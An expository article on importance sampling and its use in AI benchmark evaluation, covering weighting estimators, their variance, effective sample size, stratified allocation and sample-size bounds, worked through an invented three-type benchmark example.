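# Importance sampling and AI evaluation: estimator variance, biased test sets and tests chosen by developers

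## Target, proposal and weights: estimating a score from a biased sample

Importance sampling is a statistical method that estimates an average over one population of cases from a sample with a different make-up. Each sampled case carries a weight that compensates for how often cases like it entered the sample. Researchers working on radiation shields developed the method in the late 1940s, and statisticians, signal-processing engineers and machine-learning researchers now use it routinely.

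The method matters for AI evaluation because a benchmark (a fixed set of test items on which developers score their models) is also a sample. Its mix of items rarely matches the mix of requests that a deployed model receives, so the share of items a model passes can differ greatly from the share of requests it handles correctly. Weights can sometimes correct the difference, but computing them requires knowing how the items were chosen. For most benchmarks nobody knows this, and in some cases the developer of the tested model chose the items.

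### Monte Carlo estimates

A Monte Carlo estimate is an average over random draws, used in place of an exact calculation. *Monte Carlo*, Kahn and Mann's 1957 paper for the RAND Corporation, describes it as a game of chance whose average score over many plays equals the unknown number. Its example is the probability of throwing a total of three with two dice. The exact answer is 1/18, since two of the 36 combinations total three, but someone who could not calculate this could throw the dice many times and count the fraction of throws that total three.

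Such an estimate can be wrong because of variance or bias. Variance measures how much the results scatter across repeats of the whole procedure with fresh draws. Bias is the difference between the average of those results and the truth. The survey *Optimality in importance sampling* (LLorente and Martino, 2026) gives the variance of a simple average as the variance of a single draw divided by the number of draws, so quadrupling the draws halves the typical error. Bias may not shrink at all as the sample grows. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. For a model that handles 87.5% of requests correctly, a random sample of 300 requests gives a score with no bias and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 1.9 percentage points.

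Researchers sometimes sample from a different population than the one of interest because they can't draw from it directly, or because the cases that matter are so rare that nearly all direct draws would be wasted. In *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, Owen (2018) shows that the number of draws needed to estimate a small probability to within about 10% of its value is roughly 100 divided by that probability. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance would need a hundred billion draws. Owen's remedy is to take more samples from the important region and then correct for the distortion.

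Kahn and Mann illustrate this with a pair of dice loaded so that a one and a two each come up with probability 1/3 instead of 1/6. A total of three then comes up in 2/9 of throws, four times as often as with fair dice, so the experimenter multiplies the observed frequency by 1/4 to correct for the loading. For the same number of throws, the percentage error is slightly less than half what it was with fair dice.

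### A benchmark with three types of request

The target, p, is the distribution we want to average over. The proposal, q, is the distribution that produced the sample. The score function, f, is the quantity to average, usually 1 if the model succeeds on a case and 0 if it fails. The weight of a case x is the ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x), which is how many times as common the case is in the target as in the proposal.

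Take an invented model whose users send it three types of request, and a benchmark that contains the three types in equal numbers.

| Type of request | Share of deployed requests (target) | Share of benchmark (proposal) | Model's success rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 1/3 | 95% | 2.4 |
| Intermediate | 15% | 1/3 | 70% | 0.45 |
| Hard | 5% | 1/3 | 20% | 0.15 |

The model's true score, its success rate over deployed requests, is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 87.5%. On a benchmark of 300 items, 100 of each type, the same model passes 95 + 70 + 20 = 185 items, a raw score of 61.7%. This gap can occur even if every item is marked correctly, and a benchmark of 30,000 items in the same proportions would again give 61.7%.

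Weighting corrects the score for the benchmark's mix of requests. Each success on a routine request counts 2.4 times, because routine requests are 2.4 times as common in deployment as in the benchmark, while each success on a hard request counts 0.15 times. The weighted total is 2.4 × 95 + 0.45 × 70 + 0.15 × 20 = 262.5, and dividing by 300 gives a score of 87.5%.

### The two estimators

That calculation is the plain weighted estimator. For n sampled cases x₁ to xₙ it is

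(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ).

It is unbiased, and the proof takes two lines. The average of w(x)f(x) over draws from the proposal is

Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x)

= Σ p(x) f(x),

which is the average score over the target. (For continuous quantities, integrals replace the sums.) "Unbiased" is a statement about repeated sampling, and any one estimate can still be well off, the more so the more unequal the weights are.

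q cancels only if it is above zero wherever p(x)f(x) is nonzero, a condition called coverage. Suppose half of the benchmark's items are routine, half are intermediate and none are hard. The weights become 1.6 and 0.3, and the weighted score averages 86.5%. This is one percentage point too low because it leaves out the hard requests that the model would have handled correctly. No choice of weights can recover that point, since the sample contains no hard items.

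Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, set beside this a second formula, the self-normalised estimator, for when the weights are known only up to a constant. It divides the weighted sum of scores by the sum of the weights:

Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ).

An evaluator might know only that routine requests are 16 times as common as hard ones, and intermediate requests 3 times as common as hard ones. Because the benchmark has equal thirds of each type, the evaluator can weight routine, intermediate and hard items by 16, 3 and 1. The weighted successes total 16 × 95 + 3 × 70 + 1 × 20 = 1,750, the weights of all the items total 2,000, and the ratio is again 87.5%.

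The self-normalised estimator is biased in small samples because its denominator is also random. As Llorente and Martino note, it is still consistent, meaning that it converges on the true value as the sample grows. Its estimate also always lies between the lowest and highest scores in the sample, while the plain estimator's can fall outside that range. If 300 items drawn at random happened to include 110 routine, 100 intermediate and 90 hard ones, a model that passed them all would get 107.5% from the plain estimator and 100% from the self-normalised one.

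Self-normalising also has a stricter coverage requirement. Owen points out that q must be above zero wherever p is, even where the score is zero. On the benchmark without hard items, the self-normalised score converges to 91.1%, several points too high, because dividing by the total weight treats the 95% of requests that the benchmark covers as if they were all of them.

Importance sampling comes from both Monte Carlo simulation and survey sampling. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, finds the classical formula in a June 1949 paper by Herman Kahn. Kahn and Gerald Goertzel, who worked on the same shielding problem, at first called it "quota sampling", and the present name appeared in print in 1950. Kahn and Marshall (1953), in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*, presented it as one of three ideas for reaching a given accuracy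 with fewer samples. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed an estimator for population totals that weights each sampled unit by one over its probability of entering the sample, as the textbook chapter *Chapter 4 Unequal probability sampling* explains. According to Andral, the statistician W. Edwards Deming had already remarked that survey experts in the social sciences had known the method for years.

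### Items, outputs and conversations

In AI evaluation the sampled case x is most often a benchmark item, as in the example, but it can also be a model's output. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one can fix a prompt and ask how often the answer is harmful. The target is then the model's own distribution over answers, and the proposal might be an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, have long done something similar. They judge one policy, or way of choosing actions, using the recorded behaviour of another, as *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes.

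Logged conversations can serve the same purpose. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers took conversations from an earlier deployment, had a new model write the next reply, and used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies directly as a forecast of the rate in the new model's deployment. This gives every conversation a weight of 1, which is correct to the extent that the new model's users will bring the same mix of conversations as the old model's users did.

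Benchmarks often contain a much higher proportion of hard cases than deployment does, for good reasons. In the three-type example, a random sample of 300 deployed requests would include about 15 hard ones, compared with 100 in the benchmark. The estimate of the model's success rate on hard requests has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points with 15 requests and 4 with 100. Hard requests also account for about a third of this model's failures but only a twentieth of its traffic, so a developer looking for failures will find them more efficiently by testing hard requests.

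Oversampling hard cases is a problem only when someone reads the result as a rate over the target distribution. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for one of the company's models, lists separate evaluations with "challenging" and with "representative" prompts. OpenAI built the challenging set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and guards against misreading of the high error rates by warning that they are "not representative of average production traffic".

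Rankings can be misread in the same way as rates. Imagine a second model that succeeds on 90% of routine, 75% of intermediate and 50% of hard requests. It beats the original model by 71.7% to 61.7% on the equal-thirds benchmark, but loses by 85.75% to 87.5% on deployed requests. Which model is better depends on whether one cares about hard requests or about the average user, and a raw score with no stated target doesn't show which of these it is meant to measure. Kahn and Mann already noted a version of this problem when they wrote that a sample designed to estimate how much radiation penetrates a shield is very poor for estimating how much the shield reflects.

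### Recorded, estimated and unknown probabilities

Kahn and Mann could bias their sampling however they chose because the experimenter in a simulation has "complete control" of it. An evaluator of AI systems may have recorded the sampling probabilities, may have to estimate them afterwards, or may not know them at all.

An evaluator who draws items at random from a larger pool and records each item's chance of selection can compute exact weights, provided the target is also known. Few benchmarks are built this way. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used only random sampling. Even a random draw may come from a pool that doesn't match the target. One benchmark in the review tests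 how well models rewrite informal text as academic prose, using passages from Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. Drawing at random from the database fixes each passage's chance of selection, but the passages may look little like the drafts that users bring.

If nobody recorded the probabilities, an evaluator can try to estimate the weights afterwards. The simplest way is to sort items into domains and count the items in each. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends replacing a benchmark's domain weights, which are often equal, with each domain's share of real use, taken from usage logs or similar data. The same correction changed the score from 61.7% to 87.5% in the three-type example.

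Shi and colleagues try to predict a model's score on a new coding benchmark from its results on existing ones, without running any code for the new tasks. They convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its content, fit one statistical model to the old prompts and another to the new, and use the ratio of the two fitted probabilities as the weight. Across nine benchmarks and four versions of CodeLlama, an older family of coding models, their predictions of code-correctness scores were off by 1.1% on average and by 1.9% at worst. Their proof that the method is unbiased assumes coverage, and it does not fully apply to the method as they run it. They also cut off extreme weights so that a few prompts don't dominate the result, which reduces the estimate's variance but introduces some bias. The test was also fairly easy, since it only went from coding benchmarks to other coding benchmarks,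 and it is harder to say how well such weights would predict a score on real users' requests.

Besides coverage, estimated weights require the relation between an input and its correct label to be the same in both distributions. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states both assumptions. Similarly, for scores on coarse types of request, the model must do equally well on a given type in the benchmark and in deployment. If real users' hard requests are easier than the benchmark's hard items, and the model succeeds on 40% of them instead of 20%, its true score is 88.5%. The weighted estimate stays at 87.5% because weights change the mix of types but not the success rate within each type.

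For most benchmarks the sampling probabilities are unknown, and often the questions were never drawn at random. Bean and colleagues found that 43.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed had at least some items written by hand, 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, and 12.3% relied entirely on readily accessible datasets. When an author picks questions because they seem interesting, there is no q to divide by. One can still compute the raw average, but the selection bias, which is the difference between that average and the target average, could be large or small and in either direction. Coverage may also fail. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bars calculators, so its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built only from AIME questions contains no problems with awkward large numbers, so weighting cannot correct its score for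 a user who needs a model to handle them.

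## How mismatch between proposal and target changes the variance

An evaluator who has exact weights can remove the selection bias, and the remaining error is nearly all variance. That variance depends on the mismatch between proposal and target, the choice of estimator, and where the model fails. On the equal-thirds benchmark, one estimator has about ten times the variance of a direct sample of deployed requests, while another has slightly less variance than the direct sample.

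In the formulas, μ is the true score, and E_p and E_q are averages over the target and over the proposal.

### The two variance formulas

The plain weighted estimator is an average of n independent terms w(xᵢ)f(xᵢ), so its variance is the variance of one term divided by n. That in turn is the term's mean square minus the square of its mean. The mean is μ, and the mean square is

E_q[w²f²] = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)]² · f(x)²

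= Σ p(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x)²

= E_p[f² p/q].

The q in front cancels one of the two q's underneath, which turns an average over the proposal into an average over the target. The variance of the plain estimator is therefore

(1/n)(E_p[f² p/q] − μ²),

the form in which Chatterjee and Diaconis also give it. If the proposal equals the target, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to the variance of direct sampling, which for a success rate is μ(1 − μ)/n.

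The self-normalised estimator is a ratio of two random sums, so its variance has no such exact formula. Its error, however, can take a convenient form:

estimate − μ = [(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − μ)] / [(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)].

Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2017), in *Importance Sampling*, start their large-sample analysis from this rearrangement. The average weight under the proposal is Σ q · (p/q) = Σ p = 1, so the denominator approaches 1 as the sample grows and the error comes to depend on the numerator alone. The terms of the numerator have mean zero. The same cancellation as before then gives the large-sample variance

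(1/n) E_p[(p/q)(f − μ)²].

The plain formula contains f², while the self-normalised one contains (f − μ)². Zhou (2025) notes in *From Minimax Optimal Importance Sampling to Uniformly Ergodic Importance-tempered MCMC* that adding a constant to every score therefore leaves the self-normalised variance unchanged. It does change the plain variance, which matters a great deal when success rates are high.

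The self-normalised estimator's bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while its standard deviation shrinks only as 1/√n, so the bias is negligible in a large sample. Elvira, Martino and Robert warn in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) that it may not be negligible in small and medium samples. For 300 items drawn at random from the equal-thirds benchmark's distribution, the bias is about −0.04 percentage points and the standard deviation is 2.0 points.

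### Chi-square divergence and the effective sample size

Since the weights average 1 under the proposal, their variance is

E_q[(w − 1)²] = Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / q(x).

This sum is the chi-square divergence, χ²(p‖q). It is zero only if the two distributions are equal, and because q stands in the denominator, it grows fastest where the proposal gives little probability to something common in the target. The mean square of the weights is 1 + χ². By the cancellation above, this is also the average weight over the target, which is usually the easiest way to compute it. For the equal-thirds benchmark it is

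0.80 × 2.4 + 0.15 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 1.995,

so χ² is 0.995. The measure is not symmetric. An evaluator who went the other way, and reweighted deployed requests to estimate the equal-thirds score, would face a divergence of 2.10.

If a model passes every item, f is always 1 and the plain estimator's variance is exactly χ²/n. With χ² = 1 and 300 items, the plain estimate would vary around 100% with a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points, while the self-normalised estimate would always be 100%.

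Practitioners usually express the effect of weighting on variance as an effective sample size, the number of direct draws from the target that would give the same variance. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) defines it through the ratio of the variances of the direct and weighted estimators. Computing that ratio requires knowing the quantities that the sample is meant to estimate, so people use a rule based on the weights alone.

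Owen derives the rule by treating the weights as fixed numbers and the scores as independent draws with a common variance σ². The weighted average Σ wᵢf(xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ then has variance σ² Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)². An unweighted average of m draws has variance σ²/m, and the two are equal if

m = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In a large sample the sum of the weights is close to n and the sum of their squares close to n(1 + χ²), so the effective sample size is about

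n / (1 + χ²).

For 300 items from the equal-thirds distribution, this gives 150, which means the variance doubles. Owen marks the word "fixed" with an asterisk because the weight and the score both depend on which case was drawn.

### The equal-thirds benchmark worked out

The formulas give the following results for a sample of 300 and the model with success rates of 95%, 70% and 20%. In the two rows with random draws, the evaluator draws each item from a large pool that contains the three types in equal proportions.

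| Method | Variance relative to direct sampling | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Direct draws with the same variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sample of deployed requests | 1 | 1.9 | 300 |
| Prediction of the rule n/(1 + χ²) | 2.00 | 2.7 | 150 |
| Plain weighted estimator, random draws | 10.12 | 6.1 | 30 |
| Self-normalised estimator, random draws | 1.12 | 2.0 | 267 |
| Stratified estimator, exactly 100 items of each type | 0.97 | 1.9 | 308 |

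About 90% of the plain estimator's variance comes from chance variation in the number of routine items drawn, which averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 8. A routine item adds 2.4 × 0.95 = 2.28 to the weighted total on average, while an intermediate item adds 0.315 and a hard one 0.03. If the draw contains 110 routine, 100 intermediate and 90 hard items, and the model succeeds at its usual rates, the plain score is 95.0% instead of 87.5%. The self-normalised estimator divides by the total weight, which is 322.5 in that draw, and gives 88.4%.

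The plain estimator has about a tenth of the variance here if the evaluator counts failures instead of successes, although the choice is only a convention. A routine item adds 2.4 × 0.05 = 0.12 weighted failures on average, an intermediate item 0.135 and a hard item 0.12, so the mix of items in the draw hardly affects the estimate. Subtracting the estimated failure rate from 100% gives an unbiased estimate of the success rate, with 0.97 times the variance of direct sampling. The self-normalised estimator gives the same answer whether the evaluator counts successes or failures.

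The stratified estimator removes the random variation in the counts. The evaluator fixes the number of items of each type in advance, measures the success rate within each type, and averages the rates, weighted by the target shares. With exactly 100 items of each type, the weights add up to 300, so the plain and self-normalised estimators equal the stratified one. A benchmark with a fixed composition, such as the 300-item one in the original example, therefore has the variance in the last row, as long as its items are randomly selected within each type.

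The rule is also well off for the self-normalised estimator, whose variance it is meant to describe. An exact version of the large-sample formula contains a second term:

E_p[w(f − μ)²] = (1 + χ²) · Var_p(f) + Cov_p(w, (f − μ)²),

where Var_p(f) is the variance of direct sampling for a single draw and Cov_p is the covariance over the target. The rule drops the covariance. In the example the large weights fall on routine items, where the model nearly always succeeds and its results stay close to the average of 87.5%. The mean squared deviation from that average is 0.05 for routine items, 0.24 for intermediate ones and 0.62 for hard ones. The covariance is thus strongly negative and brings the multiple down from 1.995 to 1.12.

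The error could change in the opposite direction for a model that passes only half of the routine requests but every other case. Its results are uncertain exactly where the weights are large, so the self-normalised variance is 2.13 times the direct variance. For any model, this ratio is at most the largest weight, which is 2.4 here. Zhou proves that the largest weight is the exact worst-case ratio whenever no single case has positive probability under the target.

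*Large Language Bayes* (2025) uses the chi-square divergence to derive an upper bound on the variance. If no score lies further than δ from μ, the self-normalised variance is at most δ²(1 + χ²)/n in large samples. With δ = 0.875, this bound limits the benchmark's variance to 14 times the direct variance, which is not much help when the actual multiple is 1.12.

### What the effective sample size leaves out

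Elvira and colleagues estimate that thousands of publications use the effective sample size. They trace its formula to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong, who derived it through a series of approximations, and they doubt that the result is even a reasonable approximation. In a sequel, Kong and two co-authors conceded that the term neglected in the derivation isn't guaranteed to be small, but they considered it an advantage that the formula doesn't involve the score function.

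Elvira and colleagues test the rule by estimating the mean of a standard normal distribution. When the proposal has the right spread but the wrong centre, the rule overstates the effective sample size, and the overstatement grows with the mismatch. For a proposal centred one standard deviation from the target, the formulas above give 1 + χ² = 2.7, but a self-normalised variance 5.4 times the direct variance. The score here is x itself, so the cases furthest from the mean lie in both tails, and those in the tail away from the proposal have very large weights.

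When the proposal instead has the right centre but is somewhat too wide, weighting has lower variance than direct sampling. If the proposal's standard deviation is twice the target's, the variance is 0.86 times that of direct sampling, while the rule predicts 1.51 times. Elvira and colleagues conclude that a low effective sample size does not necessarily mean that the method is failing, although many users believe it does.

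The rule also cannot give a value below 1 or above n, although the true effective sample size approaches zero when the variance is infinite and exceeds n when the proposal is well chosen. The value does not depend on which cases the sample contains, so 300 copies of the same item with equal weights count as 300. Even a correct value of 300 means only that the sample is as good as 300 direct draws, which would almost certainly not include a one-in-a-billion failure.

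A benchmark evaluator needs the rule less than most people who use it, because the evaluator already has the scores. Estimating the variance from the formula that includes those scores takes no further model runs, though the estimate can be misleading when the sample misses a few items with large weights.

### Proposals that beat direct sampling

Weighting usually costs precision, but a suitable mismatch can save a great deal of it. To find the best proposal for the plain estimator, one has to make E_q[w²f²] as small as possible. The mean square of any quantity is at least the square of its mean, so

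E_q[(w|f|)²] ≥ (E_q[w|f|])² = (E_p|f|)²,

with equality only if w|f| is the same for every case that the proposal can draw. This requires a proposal proportional to p|f|, a choice that Chatterjee and Diaconis credit to Kahn and Marshall. If the score is never negative, E_p|f| equals μ and the minimum variance is zero.

For a success rate, p|f| is the target restricted to successes. Every draw from it is a success with weight μ, so a single draw gives exactly the right answer. But computing the weight requires knowing μ. Llorente and Martino observe that, in general, the constant that normalises the best proposal is the quantity one wants to estimate.

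Without its weights, the same sample gives a score of 100%, whether the model's true success rate is 99% or 1%. Self-normalising does not help, because the weights are all equal and cancel, and the proposal never draws failures. The sample that gives the most precise estimate with exact weights therefore gives the highest possible score to someone who has only the items.

Less extreme versions of the idea are practical. For instance, Kahn and Mann's loaded dice cut the variance to about a fifth of what fair dice would give.

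For the self-normalised estimator, the same argument with f − μ in place of f leads to a proposal proportional to p|f − μ|, which Owen attributes to Tim Hesterberg. Successes have total probability μ under the target and lie 1 − μ from the average. Failures have total probability 1 − μ and lie μ from it. Both products are μ(1 − μ), so the best proposal draws successes and failures equally often. The minimum variance is

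(1/n)(E_p|f − μ|)² = (1/n)[2μ(1 − μ)]²,

or 4μ(1 − μ) times the variance of direct sampling. At a success rate of 50% nothing can be gained. At 87.5% the factor is 0.44, and at 1% it is 0.04, a 25-fold saving. With 300 items and a true rate of 1%, the standard deviation would fall from 0.57 to 0.11 percentage points. The result is the same for a rare failure as for a rare success.

This proposal, too, depends on μ. Llorente and Martino suggest putting a provisional estimate of μ into the formula and updating it as results come in, but *Towards Adaptive Self-Normalized Importance Samplers* (2025) reports that the literature on adaptive proposals has almost always overlooked the best self-normalised proposal. Even if the evaluator guesses μ correctly, the variance stays above zero. *Generalizing self-normalized importance sampling with couplings* (2024) describes estimators that draw from two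 proposals and have reached substantially smaller errors than this minimum on several statistical problems.

All these savings come from matching the proposal to one particular score function. Zhou finds that when the score function is unknown, the proposal that minimises the worst possible inflation of the self-normalised variance is the target itself, unless a single case makes up more than half of the target. An evaluator who plans to reuse one sample to measure accuracy, tone and harmfulness therefore has good reason to use a proposal close to the distribution of real use.

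The exception can arise when the sampled cases are outputs. For example, a model might respond to a certain prompt with the same stock refusal 90% of the time. Zhou's best proposal draws the refusal half the time and otherwise draws from the other answers in their usual proportions. For any score function, the variance is then at most 0.36 times that of direct sampling, provided the evaluator can draw the other answers without generating nine refusals for each one.

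### Choosing how many items of each type to test

An evaluator cannot draw only successes, or draw successes and failures equally often, without already knowing the results. But the evaluator may well know each item's type and roughly how often the model succeeds on that type, which is enough to improve on direct sampling.

Let type k have target share p_k, and let σ_k be the standard deviation of a single result within the type, which for a success rate s_k is √(s_k(1 − s_k)). If the evaluator tests n_k items of the type, the stratified estimator has variance

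Σ p_k² σ_k² / n_k.

Adding one item of type k lowers the variance by about p_k²σ_k²/n_k². At the best allocation, this reduction must be the same for every type, since otherwise moving an item from one type to another would lower the variance further. So n_k must be proportional to p_kσ_k, and the variance becomes (Σ p_kσ_k)²/n.

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. The blog post *Neyman Allocation, only exact* (2020) credits the proof to Jerzy Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) and says that people keep rediscovering the rule in new settings. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) describe a bitter dispute over who first obtained some basic results in sampling theory, but they regard Neyman's paper as pivotal in turning the mathematics into practical plans for large random surveys.

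In the three-type example, the standard deviations are 0.218 for routine items, 0.458 for intermediate items and 0.4 for hard items. Multiplying them by the target shares gives 0.174, 0.069 and 0.020. The 300 items should be divided in proportion to these products, so about 199 should be routine, 78 intermediate and 23 hard. The variance is then 0.63 times that of direct sampling.

Most of the improvement comes from setting the number of items of each type in advance. Allocating them in proportion to deployed use (240 routine, 45 intermediate and 15 hard) gives 0.71. The equal split gives 0.97 because it assigns 100 items to hard requests, which are only 5% of use. Twenty-three hard items are enough to estimate the average over deployed requests, but too few to measure the success rate on hard requests alone.

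The evaluator has to guess the success rates or measure them in a small pilot, but these estimates need not be very accurate. An allocation halfway between the proportional one and Neyman's gives 0.65 times the direct variance, which is nearly the optimum. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a study published by Statistics Canada, proves that in general there is a range of allocations between the two over which the variance changes little. For the same reason, using one model's allocation to test another is often harmless. The second model of the earlier example, with success rates of 90%, 75% and 50%, has 0.91 times the direct variance under the first model's allocation and 0.89 times under its own.

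### Infinite variance

If there are finitely many types and the proposal covers them all, the variance is finite. For continuous features such as length, the variance can be infinite even if the proposal covers the whole target.

Suppose that the length x of a conversation, in thousands of words, follows an exponential distribution with mean 2 in deployment and mean 1 in the test set. In the usual notation, which gives one over the mean, these are Exp(1/2) and Exp(1). Their densities are ½e^(−x/2) and e^(−x), so the weight of a conversation is ½e^(x/2). The weights average 1, as they must, but their mean square is

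E_q[w²] = ∫ ¼eˣ · e⁻ˣ dx = ∫ ¼ dx,

which is infinite, since x runs from zero to infinity. The squared weights grow exactly as fast as the conversations become rarer, so every additional thousand words of length adds another quarter to the total. Only about two in a billion test conversations would exceed 20,000 words, but one of exactly that length would have a weight of 11,000.

Estimates from such a sample still converge to the right value, but very irregularly. The statistician Christian Robert, who blogs as Xi'an, used this pair of distributions in *importance sampling with infinite variance* to estimate the target's mean in 250 simulated runs of 100,000 draws each. Several runs showed huge jumps even late on, when a single extreme draw outweighed a large part of the earlier draws. With the same proposal and a target of mean 10, the true mean lay outside the range of the estimates.

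The plain estimator's variance can be finite or infinite, depending on the score function f. If the model fails in every conversation above 5,000 words, f is zero there, so the integral stops at 5,000 words and the plain estimate of the success rate has a finite variance. The self-normalised variance remains infinite because a failure's score of zero still differs from μ. Chatterjee and Diaconis base their sample-size theorems on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log weight under the target. For this pair, it is finite, at 0.31.

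The direction of the mismatch matters more than its size. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, give a formula for normal distributions. If both have the same centre, the target has variance 1 and the proposal has variance s², then

1 + χ² = s² / √(2s² − 1)

as long as s² is above one half, and otherwise it is infinite. A proposal with twice the target's standard deviation has a value of 1.51, while one with half of it has an infinite value. A test set that is more varied than real use is therefore fairly cheap to correct by weighting, and one that is much narrower may be impossible to correct with any reasonable number of items.

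Owen stresses the value of an upper limit on the weights, which rules out infinite variance when estimating a success rate. Drawing a tenth of the sample from the target would cap every weight at 10. Without such a cap, even a finite benchmark can give an estimate with very large variance. If a type of request makes up 5% of deployed use but only one in 10,000 items of the proposal, its weight is 500, and it alone contributes 25 to 1 + χ².

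### Many features at once

Real requests differ from benchmark items in many ways, such as difficulty, language, length and subject. If these features are independent of one another in both distributions, an item's weight is the product of one ratio per feature. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the features' values of 1 + χ² also multiply. Ten features, each as mismatched as difficulty is in the equal-thirds benchmark, give a combined value of 1.995¹⁰, or about 1,000. By the effective-sample-size rule, an evaluator would then need about 300,000 items to match 300 direct draws.

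Small mismatches also compound. Chatterjee and Diaconis discuss the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With a fair coin as the proposal and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time as the target, each toss contributes a factor of only 1.16, but 100 tosses together contribute about 2.8 million. Estimates that reweight a language model's outputs are at risk of the same growth, because the weight of a whole answer is a product of ratios for its tokens, the word fragments the model generates one after another.

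Agapiou and colleagues caution that the number of features does not by itself increase the variance. A feature with the same distribution in both samples contributes a factor of 1, so only features whose distributions differ increase the variance. In many applications each further feature also has less influence than the one before, so the product may level off.

A simulation in Owen's slides shows how much the choice of proposal can affect the effective sample size. A software project consists of ten tasks whose durations vary randomly, and Owen wants the probability that the project takes more than 70 days, about four times its average duration. Owen first used a proposal that made all ten tasks four times as long on average. With 10,000 draws, the effective sample size was 4.9, and a single draw had 43% of the total weight. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path,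 the chain of tasks that determines when the project ends. With 200,000 draws, the effective sample size was 7,470.

Most of the difference arises because the factors multiply. Quadrupling an exponentially distributed duration gives a factor of 16/7, or about 2.3. Multiplied across tasks, that comes to about 3,900 for ten tasks and 27 for four. By the rule, even the second sample wasted more than 96% of its draws. Yet its variance was about 1/1,200 of direct sampling's, because the draws that remained important were the long delays that Owen wanted to count.

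Weighting a benchmark on features that don't affect success therefore increases the variance without correcting any bias. If a model's success depends on difficulty alone, weighting on difficulty with the self-normalised estimator gives 1.12 times the direct variance. Adding nine irrelevant features with the same mismatch multiplies this by 1.995 for each feature, to about 560 times the direct variance. The rule's factor is exact for those nine because their weights are unrelated to the scores. But an evaluator seldom knows for certain which features are irrelevant, and leaving out one that affects success brings back part of the selection bias.

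## How many samples are needed, and when the estimated error misleads

A weighted estimate can have an enormous or even infinite variance and still land close to the truth in most runs, because a few very rare draws can account for nearly all of the variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore study the average absolute error instead. They find that keeping it small takes roughly exp(L) samples, where

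L = D(p‖q) = E_p[log w]

is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### The theorem and its worst case

The theorem has two halves. Suppose first that the sample is larger than exp(L) by a factor of eᵗ. The average absolute error of the plain estimator is then at most

√E_p[f²] · (e^(−t/4) + 2√P_p(log w > L + t/2)),

where P_p is a probability under the target. For a success rate, the first factor is at most 1. The proof separates cases with weights below e^(L+t/2) from those above. Below the cut, the ordinary variance formula gives a standard deviation of at most e^(−t/4). Cases above the cut may be missing from the sample or badly overcounted, but they matter little if the target rarely produces them.

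Now suppose the sample is smaller than exp(L) by the same factor, so it has e^(L−t) draws. Because the weights average 1 under the proposal, a single draw has a weight above e^(L−t/2) with probability at most e^(t/2−L). The chance that any draw in the sample has such a weight is therefore at most e^(−t/2). A sample without one represents only the target cases with smaller weights, and there are very few of these if the log weight stays close to L across the target. Under that condition, roughly exp(L) draws are both sufficient and necessary.

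The worst case for the plain estimator is a constant score function, such as that of a model that passes every test. The model's true score is 100%, and every part of the target contributes to it, so the estimate is too low by whatever share of the target the sample misses. With far too few samples, the estimate is close to zero. If the model failed all the missing cases, leaving them out would not lower its estimate.

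The self-normalised estimator estimates the constant function exactly, but Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar theorem for it with a different worst case, in which a model succeeds only where the weight is below e^(L−t/2). The model's true score is close to zero, but a sample that is too small will probably contain no failures, making the estimate 100%.

The theorem can give a guarantee even when the variance is infinite, as in the example of conversation lengths. In that example, it limits the average error in a success rate to 24 percentage points after 10,000 conversations. This is a weak guarantee, and according to the paper, the bounds may not be tight.

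For the equal-thirds benchmark, exp(L) is only 1.6, so the theorem hardly constrains the sample size. But the divergences of independent features add, so ten features with the same mismatch give an exp(L) of about 130, compared with about 1,000 for 1 + χ².

### A hundred coin tosses

In Chatterjee and Diaconis's coin-toss example, with a fair coin as the proposal and a 70% coin as the target, the variance criterion 1 + χ² is 2.8 million for 100 tosses. The theorem gives a much smaller number, exp(L), which is about 3,700 because each toss adds 0.082 to the divergence and L is therefore 8.23. Under the target, the log weight has a standard deviation of 3.9, so a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the weight by about 50.

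The table shows how far into the target distribution each sample size typically reaches. The last column shows roughly how much the plain estimator would underestimate the pass rate of a model that passes every test.

| Number of draws | Origin of the number | Highest count of heads in a typical sample | Share of the target above that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | exp(L), divided by 50 | 62 | 95% |
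| 3,700 | exp(L) | 68 | 63% |
| 180,000 | exp(L), multiplied by 50 | 72 | 30% |
| 2.8 million | 1 + χ² | 75 | 11% |
| 280 million | 100 × (1 + χ²) | 78 | 3% |

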